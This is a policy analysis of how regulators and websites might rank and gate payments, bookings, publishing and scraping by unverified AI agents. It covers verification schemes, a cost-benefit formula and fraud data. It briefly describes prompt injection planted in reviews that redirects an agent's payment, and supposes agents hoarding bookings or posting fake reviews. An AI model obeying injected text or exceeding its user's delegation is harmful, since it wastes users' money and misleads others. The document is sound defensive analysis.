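# Which online actions to restrict first for unverified AI agents

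## AI agents, verification and the four kinds of online action

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on websites, or through other software, for a person or organisation. An agent told to find and book a cheap flight opens pages, compares fares, fills in the passenger form and pays. Meta and OpenAI offer agents to the public, called Muse and dots respectively. Website operators often cannot tell which agent is acting, or for whom. Regulators and platforms can limit these agents in four broad classes of action, or action surfaces: payments, bookings, publishing (posting reviews, comments or articles) and scraping (collecting data from web pages by machine). Limiting all four at once would shut out a lot of harmless software and the people who rely on it, so it matters which they limit first.

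### The blocks of autumn 2026

Large websites have already started restricting AI agents on their own sites. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon stopped Muse from shopping on Amazon.com in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency. Amazon had first asked Meta to keep the agent away, but Meta refused. Shoppers who still try to use Muse there get an automatic message about "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent", which Amazon treats as a breach of its customer terms. *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026) adds that Amazon lets no outside agent buy from its store and builds its own agents.

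More refusals followed in October. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes The Verge's survey of these refusals. Yelp, the review site, admitted only agents that paid for its data licensing programme. Delta Air Lines prevented agents from booking tickets for users, and two financial firms blocked them from customer accounts. Some users found that their agents could no longer use Cars.com and Amtrak as they had before, though neither company had announced a change.

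Delta seems to refuse AI agents in practice rather than through a declared policy. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that Delta has said it has no partnership under which outside agents can book on its platforms. United Airlines declared a ban on 11 November, which *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026) calls the first such move by a US airline. United's contract with passengers now prohibits "the use of AI Agents to make, modify or service a Ticket", and the airline may cancel a reservation that breaks the rule.

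United gave two reasons. First, a traveller who gives an agent login details may expose personal data, and the agent may then buy the wrong thing, change the account or spend the traveller's air miles. Second, federal rules require passengers to confirm in person that their bags hold nothing banned. But passengers make that declaration at check-in, so the rule supports a human step there and has little bearing on buying a ticket three weeks earlier. Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) reproduces a CBS News passage in which Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, offers a commercial explanation. He says United does not want yet another intermediary between itself and its customers, or to pay for a surge of flight searches by bots.

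Amazon restricted sales, the airlines restricted ticketing and Yelp charged for reading. Each company restricted the activity where it had the most to lose, and none cited publishing among its reasons. Other companies opened the same kinds of services to agents. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy made agreements with Meta that let Muse shop on their sites, Shopify opened its network of storefronts to agents, and Southwest built a plugin that lets ChatGPT users browse its flights. The danger of an agent's purchase probably doesn't fully explain the restrictions, since Walmart and Amazon made opposite decisions about the same agent. Part of the difference may be that a retailer with an agreement knows which agent is arriving and on what terms, though Amazon could presumably have made an agreement too.

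### Operators, users and where an agent runs

Most of these disputes involve three parties. The user is the person who gives the instruction. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent, such as Meta for Muse or OpenAI for dots. The site is whoever receives the request. Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, used much the same terms in a position paper of 5 November 2026. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes that paper at length.

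Where an agent's browser runs greatly affects how much a site can tell about the user. A cloud-hosted agent uses a browser in the operator's data centre, so the site sees the data centre's network address and an unfamiliar browser, and loses most of the information it would normally have about the user. This triggers security checks designed for another purpose. *why web authentication breaks for ai agents*, published by Gradient, which invests in companies that build browser agents, lists some of them. Login systems flag "impossible travel", where the same account appears on two continents within minutes. Other checks assume one device per person, a stable location, or clicks at human speed. An honest cloud-hosted agent can fail all of these checks while doing exactly what its user asked.

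A local agent, such as the well-known OpenClaw, runs on the user's own machine, often in a browser where the user has already logged in. Its requests come from the user's home connection and carry the user's cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise returning visitors. Apart from their speed and rhythm, these requests look roughly the same as those the user would make by clicking. The user may also be the operator, so there may be no company to complain to.

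A general rule against agents would probably affect cloud-hosted agents from large companies most, because they are the easiest to spot, even though they have an operator that a site or a court could hold to account. Cloudflare's paper deals mainly with hosted agents and covers local ones separately near the end.

### One request across the four surfaces

Suppose a user tells an agent: "Book me a table for four on Friday and pay the deposit."

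The agent begins by reading. It looks up restaurants, opens their menus and goes through reviews. Technically this is the same as scraping, since software fetches a page and extracts its content, and only the scale and purpose differ. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) separates three kinds of AI-related crawler: those that collect training data, those that fetch pages to help an assistant answer a question, and those that feed a search engine. A site that cannot tell them apart may block the diner's agent when trying to stop a training crawler. This mistake is a false block, which means that a gate has turned away a legitimate person or agent. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists it among the reasons that agents get stuck.

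Restrictions on reading also draw the most principled opposition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that automated access to public pages is a central benefit of an open internet. Journalists and watchdogs use it to investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive uses it to preserve old copies of websites, and comparison tools use it to find shoppers better prices.

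Next the agent logs in. This usually gives it access to the remaining three action surfaces, though login is not one itself. The agent needs the user's password or some substitute for it. Browserbase hosts browsers for agents, and its *Showing up on the web with agent identity* describes one option, an arrangement with the password manager 1Password that lets an agent use the credentials in a user's vault. That is safer than pasting a password into a chat window. But a successful login still shows the site only that someone or something holds the right credentials, which is United's main complaint.

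The agent then books the eight o'clock slot by submitting a name and phone number. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* also uses booking a table as an example of the point where agents start doing things. A booking makes something scarce unavailable to others. If the agent reserves at three restaurants to keep its user's options open, two will hold a Friday table for nobody and won't find out until that evening.

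The agent then pays the restaurant a £40 deposit, using a card number or a digital wallet. It may pay the wrong restaurant or the wrong amount. It may also fall for a prompt injection, which is text planted in a page or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. That text could have been in one of the reviews the agent read at the start, so even a seemingly harmless step like reading reviews can affect where the money goes.

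When a user asks an agent to post a restaurant review, the agent is publishing, which affects people other than the user and the restaurant. Other diners cannot tell whether the user wrote the review or even ate there. The site receives the same sort of request whether the agent is posting one honest review or the first of a thousand fake ones.

### Degrees of verification

An agent is unverified if the receiving site cannot check its operator, user or permission. This includes cases where the site can check one of these but not the others.

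The undeclared agent is at the lowest level of verification and presents itself as an ordinary browser. A self-declared agent gives its name in the user agent, a line of text in each web request that identifies the software making the request. OpenAI's assistant, for example, uses the name ChatGPT-User. Anyone can put that name into any program, so the line helps a site tell honest agents apart but doesn't protect it against dishonest ones.

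A signed agent goes further, since its operator attaches a cryptographic signature that outsiders cannot forge. The site then knows where the request came from, but not who is behind it. Only an agent at the highest degree of verification can show a user and a permission that the site can check. This permission, called a delegation, is a user's grant of limited authority to an agent, ideally in a form that the site can check and the user can revoke. For the restaurant, it might read "one table, this Friday, deposit of no more than £40".

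Delegation is the least developed part of agent verification. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources on standards, products and regulation. It found that OAuth, the protocol behind most "log in with" buttons, handles a single hand-over of authority well but cannot track authority down a chain, as when the booking agent passes the deposit to a separate payment agent. In a sound chain, each hand-over narrows the permission, so the payment agent could spend £40 at that restaurant and nothing anywhere else. No deployed standard lets a site check that this has happened. Practice inside companies is not much better. *AI Identity* cites figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

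### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard by which automated clients sign their web requests so that sites can check who sent them. Cloudflare announced its support in 2025, and Cloudflare's *The age of agents* applies the method to agents directed by an end user.

1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a known address on its own web domain.
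2. When the agent is about to contact a site, the operator's software assembles a short text. The text includes the name of the site, the time of signing, an expiry time and a reference to the key.
3. The software signs that text with the private key. It attaches the signature to the request, together with a pointer to the place where the public key can be found.
4. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed text or used a different key. The expiry time stops an eavesdropper from copying a signed request and using it next week.
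5. The site decides what to do with a request whose sender it now knows. Nothing in the standard obliges it to let the agent in.

Browserbase fairly compares the result to a passport, which establishes who issued it and is useful only at borders where officials accept it.

The signature identifies the operator's key, so all the users of one agent can look alike to the site. It contains no evidence that the user asked for the booking. It need not cover the content of an order either, because the signed text can be as little as the site's name and the timing details. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee its behaviour. A prompt injection can also take over an agent halfway through a task while every signature stays valid.

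Anyone can register a domain and publish a key, so a site learns very little from a valid signature if it doesn't know the operator. Somebody has to keep a list of operators worth trusting. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare keeps this list on its own network. Operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and they drop off the list if their traffic goes quiet. The critique grants that this is sensible quality control for paying customers. However, a small operator with a handful of users could do everything right and still be blocked.

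Even so, honest operators have good reason to want signatures. Slides on reCAPTCHA, Google's system for telling people from bots, were presented to the Web Bot Auth group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The slides describe agents as "guilty by association", because so much abuse is automated that anti-abuse systems put great effort into finding automation of any kind. A signature gives a site some basis for treating one automated visitor differently from another.

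### Cloudflare's identity scale and the Hashed User ID

*Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, by Bryan Becker of Cloudflare (5 November 2026), addresses the identity of the user, which Web Bot Auth leaves open. It starts from the principle that the business relationship between a user and a site, and the security duties of everyone involved, should survive when an agent acts on the user's behalf. A site should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" that user as if they had visited in person. The paper therefore sets out a four-level scale of user identity. This scale grades the person behind the agent, whereas a Web Bot Auth signature identifies the agent's operator, and a site could know a great deal about one and nothing about the other.

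The Hashed User ID is the practical companion to the scale. If one of Muse's users keeps making restaurant reservations and never turns up, a booking site that sees only Muse has to tolerate this or block every Muse user. With a Hashed User ID, it can block only that account. A hash is a code computed from data, such as an account number, in a way that is hard to reverse. The same account always gives the same code, so a site can recognise a returning user without learning the person's name. How well this works depends on how easily the operator lets people open new accounts, since each new account gets a new code. The code also doesn't prove what the user has permitted.

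Cloudflare sells these controls, so its forecasts should be read with that in mind. According to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), automation accounts for more than half of the traffic to sites on its network, and agents are the fastest-growing part. That figure includes all kinds of bots. In the November paper, the company argues that sites will soon be unable to simply block agents, because agents may outnumber human visitors, but Rijo notes that it gives neither a figure for current agent traffic nor a date when agents would overtake humans. The tools it launched that week, described in Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), let customers see which agents visit and manage their access, including by blocking them only on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare has also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take the work to standards bodies,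 but has not named its members. The problem of one bad user behind a shared agent is real regardless of Cloudflare's commercial interest.

### Kinds of gate

A gate is any condition that a site, a payment firm or a regulator places on an action. Gates range from very light to absolute, and most of them can apply to any of the four kinds of online action.

- Disclosure asks an agent only to identify itself as one, for instance by sending an honest name such as ChatGPT-User.
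- Proof of identity asks for evidence of the name, such as a Web Bot Auth signature.
- A test tries to separate people from software. The familiar example is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for a human visitor.
- A confirmation brings the user back for one step, as when an airline passenger must personally declare what is in a bag.
- A cap limits how much an agent can do. Gupta (2026), in *Cloudflare's new plan for AI agents*, describes tools that give an agent an identity and a spending limit.
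- A delay leaves time for second thoughts or inspection. A forum might hold a new account's first post until a moderator has read it.
- A fee makes the agent or its operator pay for access, as Yelp does through its licensing programme. In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets from which agents could pay such charges themselves.
- A block refuses the action outright, as Amazon did with Muse.

One site can use several of these on a single visit. A restaurant platform could let any agent read its menus, require a signature before a booking, ask the user to approve the deposit on their phone, and delay publishing a review for a day. This would fit Cloudflare's point in April 2026 that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and that sites need to know a visitor's intent and behaviour more than whether the visitor is human.

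The gates need different amounts of verification. A cap of two bookings per person has little effect if the site cannot tell apart the people using the same agent. A block on a named agent works only while the site can recognise that agent. A CAPTCHA doesn't require identity, which is why sites have relied on it for so long, but it cannot distinguish a diner's agent from a fraudster's.

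## How severity, reversibility and enforceability set an order

A regulator with a small staff cannot restrict payments, bookings, publishing and scraping all at once. Suppose it has to choose between making users confirm every payment and holding every new review for a day. Either measure would stop some abuse and inconvenience some honest people, so the regulator needs to weigh the harm prevented against the inconvenience.

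### The net benefit of a gate

For a surface with n actions in a given period, the net benefit of a gate is:

n·p·L·(1−r)·e − n·(1−p)·f·c

The part before the minus sign is the harm that the gate prevents. The share of actions that are harmful is p, the loss from each one (its severity) is L, and the share of that loss later recovered (its reversibility) is r. Enforceability, e, is the share of harmful actions that the gate stops after allowing for evasion and displacement (abuse moving to a less restricted channel). The part after the minus sign is the loss to everyone else. The gate wrongly blocks a share f of the harmless actions, and each false block causes a loss of c.

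Because the terms are multiplied, a gate that stops none of a harm is worth nothing, however severe the harm. Every input in this table is invented to show the arithmetic for a million actions on each surface, although real measurements exist for some terms, such as displacement in card fraud and false blocks of declared agents.

| Surface | p | L | r | e | f | c | Harm prevented | Cost of false blocks | Net benefit |
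|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 0.2% | $400 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2% | $5 | $336,000 | $99,800 | +$236,200 |
| Bookings | 1% | $40 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3% | $2 | $80,000 | $59,400 | +$20,600 |
| Publishing | 3% | $10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5% | $1 | $72,000 | $48,500 | +$23,500 |
| Scraping | 5% | $0.02 | 0 | 0.2 | 10% | $0.05 | $200 | $4,750 | −$4,550 |

In the payments row, 2,000 of the million payments are harmful and cost victims a total of $800,000. Victims recover 30%, leaving $560,000 in losses, and the gate prevents 60% of that. It also turns away 19,960 of the 998,000 honest payments, at a cost of $5 each.

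Payments would stay in first place unless enforceability fell from 0.6 to about 0.22 or recovery rose from 30% to about 74%, at which point publishing would overtake them. Scraping stays last even with a perfect gate, which would prevent $1,000 of harm at a cost of $4,750. The scraping gate in the table would break even only if each harmful page fetch cost the site about 48 cents instead of two.

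The middle of the order is much less stable. If the loss from a harmful booking is $50 instead of $40, the net benefit for bookings rises to $40,600 and they move ahead of publishing. The two tie at a loss of just $41.45. Nobody knows the cost of a hoarded restaurant table or a fake review to within a dollar and a half, so the formula cannot rank these two surfaces without much better data.

The table also leaves out the cost of running the gate. A single moderator's salary would wipe out the gain on bookings or publishing. The table also uses the same number of actions for every surface, whereas a regulator would have to use real volumes. Bookings would need to outnumber payments by more than eleven to one for the two gates to be worth the same.

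### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

The idea of adding up harms and the costs of preventing them comes from accident law. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in a 1970 book that accident law exists mainly to minimise the sum of the two. Posner (2005) recounts in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* that the practical advice was to find the "cheapest cost avoider" and make that party legally responsible. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) added in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that if nobody can tell who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily pay or persuade that party to act.

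Who is best placed to restrict an agent depends on where it is acting. A bank can see that a payee is new to an account, which a shop cannot. A restaurant can ask for a deposit. The agent's operator is best placed to deal with prompt injection, since it can screen the pages its agent reads, while a restaurant whose reviews contain the planted text may never notice it. An operator can also slow its crawler by changing one setting. Without that, thousands of small sites would each need their own defences. But relying on the operator only works if it can be found and given a reason to act. When an agent is unverified, the job often falls to the site, even if the site does it badly. Card networks look like a good fallback, because their terms already bind banks and merchants.

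Posner's criticisms of the book apply here too. One is that compensation moves a loss from one party to another without eliminating it. If a bank refunds a victim out of its own funds, the money is still gone, so r should count only what is recovered from the thief or actually undone. Another is that Calabresi condemned the existing negligence system without looking at how it worked in practice. For example, Calabresi asserted that workers' compensation had cut workplace accidents enormously, when it may not have made any systematic difference. The table's inputs are invented, so it should be treated with the same suspicion until someone fills it with data.

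### Gates in advance or lawsuits afterwards

Regulators could also leave agents alone and make whoever causes harm pay for it. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that decide between regulation and liability:

- whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk
- whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full
- whether the injurer would actually face a lawsuit
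- what each system costs to run.

The threat of a lawsuit is weak when an agent is unverified. A victim who can't find the operator can't sue, and an operator working alone may have little money to pay damages.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) expresses this mathematically, using different letters from the gate formula. A party spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)·h. A party that fears only lawsuits will instead minimise x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where q is the chance of a suit and y is everything the party owns. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator owns $2,000, has a one in four chance of being sued, and runs an agent that could do $10,000 of harm. The operator's expected liability for an accident is only $500, so it takes far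 too little care.

In this model, regulation works best alone if the chance that victims sue (q) or the injurer's ability to pay (y) is low enough, and liability works best alone if victims always sue and injurers can always pay. Between these extremes, using both works best. The regulator can then set a looser standard than it would without liability, because liability makes the riskier parties exceed that standard. So a signed agent from a large company could reasonably face lighter restrictions than an undeclared agent doing the same thing, since the company has money to pay for harm.

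A middle course is to penalise an act whether or not it causes harm. United's right to cancel a ticket that an agent bought is one such penalty. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, illustrates the advantage with an act that gains a person $50 but has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. The expected harm is $100, more than the gain, so the act is worth deterring. A penalty that applies only after harm must be at least $500 to deter the person, so it works only on people with at least that much to lose. A certain penalty of $100 for the act itself deters anyone with at least $50 to lose. A modest fine for disguising an agent might therefore deter an operator too poor to be deterred by damages.

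But even a fine requires an identifiable person to pay it. Shavell's example of the opposite case is a reservoir, where a fence is better because polluters are hard to catch and a fence is cheap to build. This is the best argument for gates on unverified agents, provided that the gates are cheap and keep out the agents that would do harm.

Insurance could help when the operator can't pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the idea to the most advanced AI, argues that insurance has to be compulsory in such cases, because nobody buys cover against debts they could never be made to pay. Insurance would not help a victim who cannot find the operator. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) draw a similar distinction in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, between insolvent injurers and those whom victims never sue.

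Stricter liability could also backfire. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers holding agents built for one field, perhaps booking or payments, to a higher standard than general-purpose agents. Large developers might then avoid building them, leaving them to poorer companies with less reliable products. A badly designed gate could similarly drive away the operators who identify themselves.

### Losses that nobody can undo

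Irreversibility does more than lower r. It also makes waiting valuable, as Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed for the development of land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in two periods. An authority can develop a tract of land now or leave it alone. Development is permanent, and the authority will learn only at the start of the second period whether it was a good idea. If it waits, it can choose the better use once it knows. Writing B(1) for the second-period benefit of developed land and B(0) for that of preserved land, and E for an expected value, the gain from being able to learn before choosing is:

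E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

This difference, the option value, is never negative. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Suppose a payment platform is deciding whether to let unverified agents send money to new payees, and it could never withdraw the feature after opening it. Next year the feature will either gain users $100,000 or cost them $80,000, with equal probability. If the platform opens it now, the expected value for next year is $10,000. If the platform waits to learn which outcome to expect, it will open the feature only in the good case, which is worth $50,000 on average. The option value of waiting is the difference, $40,000, so the platform should open the feature now only if users would gain more than that this year.

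A platform can switch such a feature off in an afternoon, which weakens the argument a good deal. The OECD notes that delay has this extra value only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. For agents, the irreversible part is the damage done before the switch-off, such as savings that have left the country or a home address that strangers have read. Restrictions can also do permanent damage, for example if a two-year ban bankrupts a small agent company.

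A total ban also prevents people from learning by use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology whose dangers people discover partly by waiting and partly by scaling it up. In the model, the best guarantee against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the technology may grow and changes as evidence comes in. For agent payments, that would favour a spending cap over either a ban or unrestricted access, with the cap rising each quarter if losses stay low.

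Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes and set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. Somebody has a full record of the earlier state.
2. The person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A refund usually fails the second condition because a bank or merchant has to agree to it. Deleting a review fails the third if anyone has already read it. A restaurant booking cancelled within a minute may meet all three conditions, but one cancelled on the day of the meal does not if the restaurant has already turned other diners away.

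Sufi then reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two tools from the payments company Stripe unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft classification and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. This was one co-author's assisted review, so it doesn't give an error rate. Still, if single tools with written specifications are this hard to classify, an average r for "all bookings" is very rough.

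Partial recovery should also count for less than full recovery. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's actions for reversibility, giving full weight to a true inverse, reduced weight to compensation, and a score of zero to effects on outsiders. Similarly, r in the gate formula should be lower for a refund that arrives after three months of phone calls than for one that arrives overnight.

### Rare harms and false alarms

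Most online actions are harmless, so even an accurate test for harmful ones can be wrong about most of the actions it flags. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains the problem with a medical example. A test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

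Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, would account for 20 of them. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate.

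The payments row has a milder form of the same problem. If no fraud moves elsewhere, the gate stops 1,200 harmful payments and 19,960 honest ones, so about 94% of its blocks are false. The gate is still worthwhile on those numbers, because each harmful payment costs $280 after recovery and each false block costs $5. The scraping gate has a lower proportion of false blocks, about 90%, but loses money because there is so little harm to prevent. A low base rate alone is therefore not a reason to leave a surface ungated. But the gate has to be easy to get past for people it stops by mistake, for instance by asking for a tap on a phone instead of refusing the action.

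People also stop paying attention to approval requests. Axelsson cites research on power stations and other industrial plants suggesting that most operators lose all faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless tasks that an AI agent had carried out and found that their safeguard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless requests will probably approve a harmful one too, so the e of a confirmation gate may fall with use.

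Regulators have options between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for systems in which attackers are a tiny share of users. A bank could similarly hold a suspicious transfer for an hour while it looks for a second sign of fraud.

### Harms without a price

The formula needs a dollar figure for L, and some harms don't have an obvious one. A thousand fake comments on a planning proposal may cost no one any money and still make residents give up on public consultation.

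The harm from fake comments can't be priced the way economists usually price a human life, by looking at what people accept in exchange for small risks. If workers demand $500 to bear a one in 10,000 risk of death, the implied value of a life is $5 million. Posner defends this method, but it relies on workers who choose the risk and are paid for it. Nobody chooses how many fake comments to live with, and most of the damage falls on people who never posted anything, so there is no comparable behaviour to observe.

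With the invented inputs, publishing moves ahead of payments in the order if each harmful post does about $24 of lasting damage to public debate, beyond the loss already counted. Someone who thinks a fake comment does more harm than that should gate publishing first, if the gate works as well as assumed. But believing the harm is enormous doesn't raise e, and a gate that stops very few fake posts is still a poor gate, however valuable public debate is.

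Fairness is a separate problem. Calabresi and Melamed list distribution and other considerations of justice alongside efficiency, and hold that a society may forbid the sale of some entitlements. The average cost of a false block, c, can hide a large cost to a few people. A false block that costs $5 on average might mildly annoy most users while leaving a blind user unable to buy groceries without help. A regulator could reasonably refuse to accept that harm whatever the total cost, and require an alternative route for such users before any restriction takes effect.

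### Differences within a surface

The "payments" surface includes both a grocery order and a transfer of someone's savings to a stranger. Actions within a surface may well differ more than the surfaces differ from each other.

Suppose the million payments in the example consist of 50,000 transfers to new payees and 950,000 ordinary purchases. Each group contains 1,000 harmful payments, but the harmful transfers cost $700 each and the harmful purchases $100. The totals and all other inputs match the original example. A gate on the transfers alone has a net benefit of $289,100, while a gate on the purchases alone has a net loss of $52,900. The regulator in the original example gated all payments for a net benefit of $236,200, and would have done better to gate only the transfers.

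Shavell's 1983 model gives the same result in general form. A regulator who can't tell parties apart must set one standard for all, and the best single standard suits a party of average risk. Low-risk parties then take more care than they should, and high-risk parties take less.

Severity is an imperfect guide to which actions are dangerous. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded runs in which an attack on an agent had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A rule that gated only high-severity actions would have covered 9 of them, and a rule that gated everything except reading would have covered 18. Their own safeguard covered all 29 because, once an agent had read data, it treated even an ordinary web request as a possible leak. The runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model several generations old, and nobody tested whether gating these actions would have prevented the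 harm. But the result does show that a page fetch that is harmless at the start of a task can be dangerous after the agent has read data.

This objection seems right, but the surface still largely determines who could install a gate and what they can see. Banks, for example, know about payees, and forums know about posts. So a regulator might use the order of surfaces to decide which industry to talk to first, then gate only the riskiest actions in that industry.

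### Login and account creation

Logging in gives access to booking, paying and publishing, and someone has to create an account before anyone can log in. Restricting account creation might therefore replace separate restrictions on those later actions.

There is a good case for restricting account creation early, because many later gates depend on accounts being scarce. Under a cap of two bookings per account, someone with 500 accounts can make 1,000 bookings, and Cloudflare's Hashed User ID has the same weakness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes giving each person at most one root credential, and tying every agent to the person behind it, as a foundational control. The paper compares this with sign-up checks that use an identity document, a phone number or a credit card, none of which is easy to obtain in bulk. It treats detecting fake accounts by their behaviour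 as a way to recover after prevention has failed.

Sign-up also happens rarely, so a check there makes few mistakes. If the million payments come from 5,000 accounts, and the check wrongly stops 5% of honest applicants at a cost of $20 each, those mistakes cost about $5,000 in total. False blocks at the payment gate cost almost twenty times as much. These figures are also invented, and $20 may be too low for someone who has no identity document and loses all access.

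Login is different, because people log in constantly and nearly always for harmless reasons. In a 2003 chapter, Shavell reasons that if the state doesn't know whether a person carrying a gun will threaten anybody with it, it may do better to punish people who brandish guns than to stop everyone from carrying them. Blocking agents at login would likewise stop an agent that checks a delivery date along with one that empties an account.

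A program can also use valid credentials, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out, so a site might want a stronger check at login. But Otsuka and colleagues note that human authentication relies on a body, a device or a secret belonging to one person who can't easily be copied, and agents have no equivalent. A login check also doesn't cover a local agent in a browser where its user has already logged in, or a scraper that reads public pages.

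Websites could instead offer agents separate, more limited access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends authenticating both the agent's software and the person who delegates authority to it. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes one design, in which the user asks an authorisation service for a temporary key and states how far they trust the agent. The service sets the key's lifetime based on that trust and releases the key only if the agent belongs to the expected group. An agent with a low-trust key might have a few minutes to check a booking. The site would still need to restrict payments, because a valid key doesn't protect against prompt injection.

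## What fraud statistics show about controls on payments

Payments have better records than bookings, publishing or scraping because banks and card networks have counted their losses for decades. Those records show how fraud changed after new controls came in, though none of the series used here separates payments by AI agents from other payments. They are still relevant because a control on agent payments would probably be a version of one banks have already tried, such as a second check on the payer, a check on the payee's name or a duty to refund victims.

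### Chip cards and the move to online fraud

A magnetic stripe holds the same data every time, so a thief who copies it has a working card. A chip calculates a new code for each payment, using a key that never leaves the chip. American shops were slow to buy chip readers and had little reason to hurry, since the bank that issued the card usually absorbed the cost of counterfeit fraud. In October 2015 the card networks shifted that cost to the shop or its bank if someone used a copy of a chip card at a shop that could only read stripes.

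Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at US merchants with chip readers fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. The Federal Reserve's payments study, which covered all card fraud, found that in-person fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016. But remote card fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details without the card, rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion over the same period.

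Remote fraud rose by more than shop fraud fell, but online shopping was growing quickly anyway, so some of the increase may have had nothing to do with the chip. If remote fraud would have risen by 15% without the chip, that growth accounts for $0.5 billion of the increase, and the other $0.7 billion is about 86% of the fall in shop fraud. If it would have risen by 30%, less than a quarter of the lost shop fraud moved online. In the gate formula, a chip reader that stopped every counterfeit would have an enforceability of 0.14 on the first assumption and almost 0.8 on the second. Nobody could observe how fast remote fraud would have grown without the chip, so we don't know which figure is closer.

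The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, puts British losses from counterfeit cards at £36.9 million in 2016 and £4.7 million in 2025. UK Finance credits the long decline to the adoption of chips, first in Britain and then abroad, where criminals had been using the counterfeit cards. Losses from remote purchase fraud barely changed, from £432.3 million in 2016 to £423.5 million in 2025, but the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million and the average loss fell from £300 to £132.

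Those years begin about a decade after Britain adopted chips, so the figures don't cover the original displacement, but counterfeiting never returned to its earlier level. Card spending also grew, and total card fraud fell from 8.4p to 5.7p for every £100 spent. That is a success, even if millions of people have had to cancel their cards over fairly small sums.

### Strong customer authentication in Europe

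An AI agent can't put a card into a reader, so it can only make remote card payments, where most card fraud happens. In 2024, criminals took about 9.1 cents of every €100 in remote payments on cards issued in the European Economic Area, compared with 0.7 cents for in-person payments (European Banking Authority and European Central Bank, *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*).

The European Union's main control on remote payments is strong customer authentication (SCA), which requires the payer to supply at least two of three things: something they know, something they have and something they are. A password and a tap on a registered phone would be enough. For remote payments, the authentication code must also be specific to the amount and the payee, so a thief who intercepts the code for a €40 deposit can't use it to send €4,000 elsewhere. The rule took effect in September 2019, but regulators gave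 firms until the end of 2020 to apply it to online card payments.

In 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area (EEA) that did not use strong customer authentication (SCA) had twice the fraud rate of those that did. When the merchant's bank was outside the EEA, the fraud rate without SCA was three times the rate with it by value, and four times by number of payments. Card payments to merchants outside the EEA, where SCA may not be required, had about 17 times the fraud rate of domestic ones.

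I would be wrong to read the factor of two as the effect of SCA on any one payment.

Both groups mix shop and online payments, and banks choose which payments to exempt. The joint series starts in 2022, when the rule was already in force, so it can't be used to compare fraud before and after the rule. But banks are supposed to exempt the safer payments, which makes the lower card fraud under SCA more impressive.

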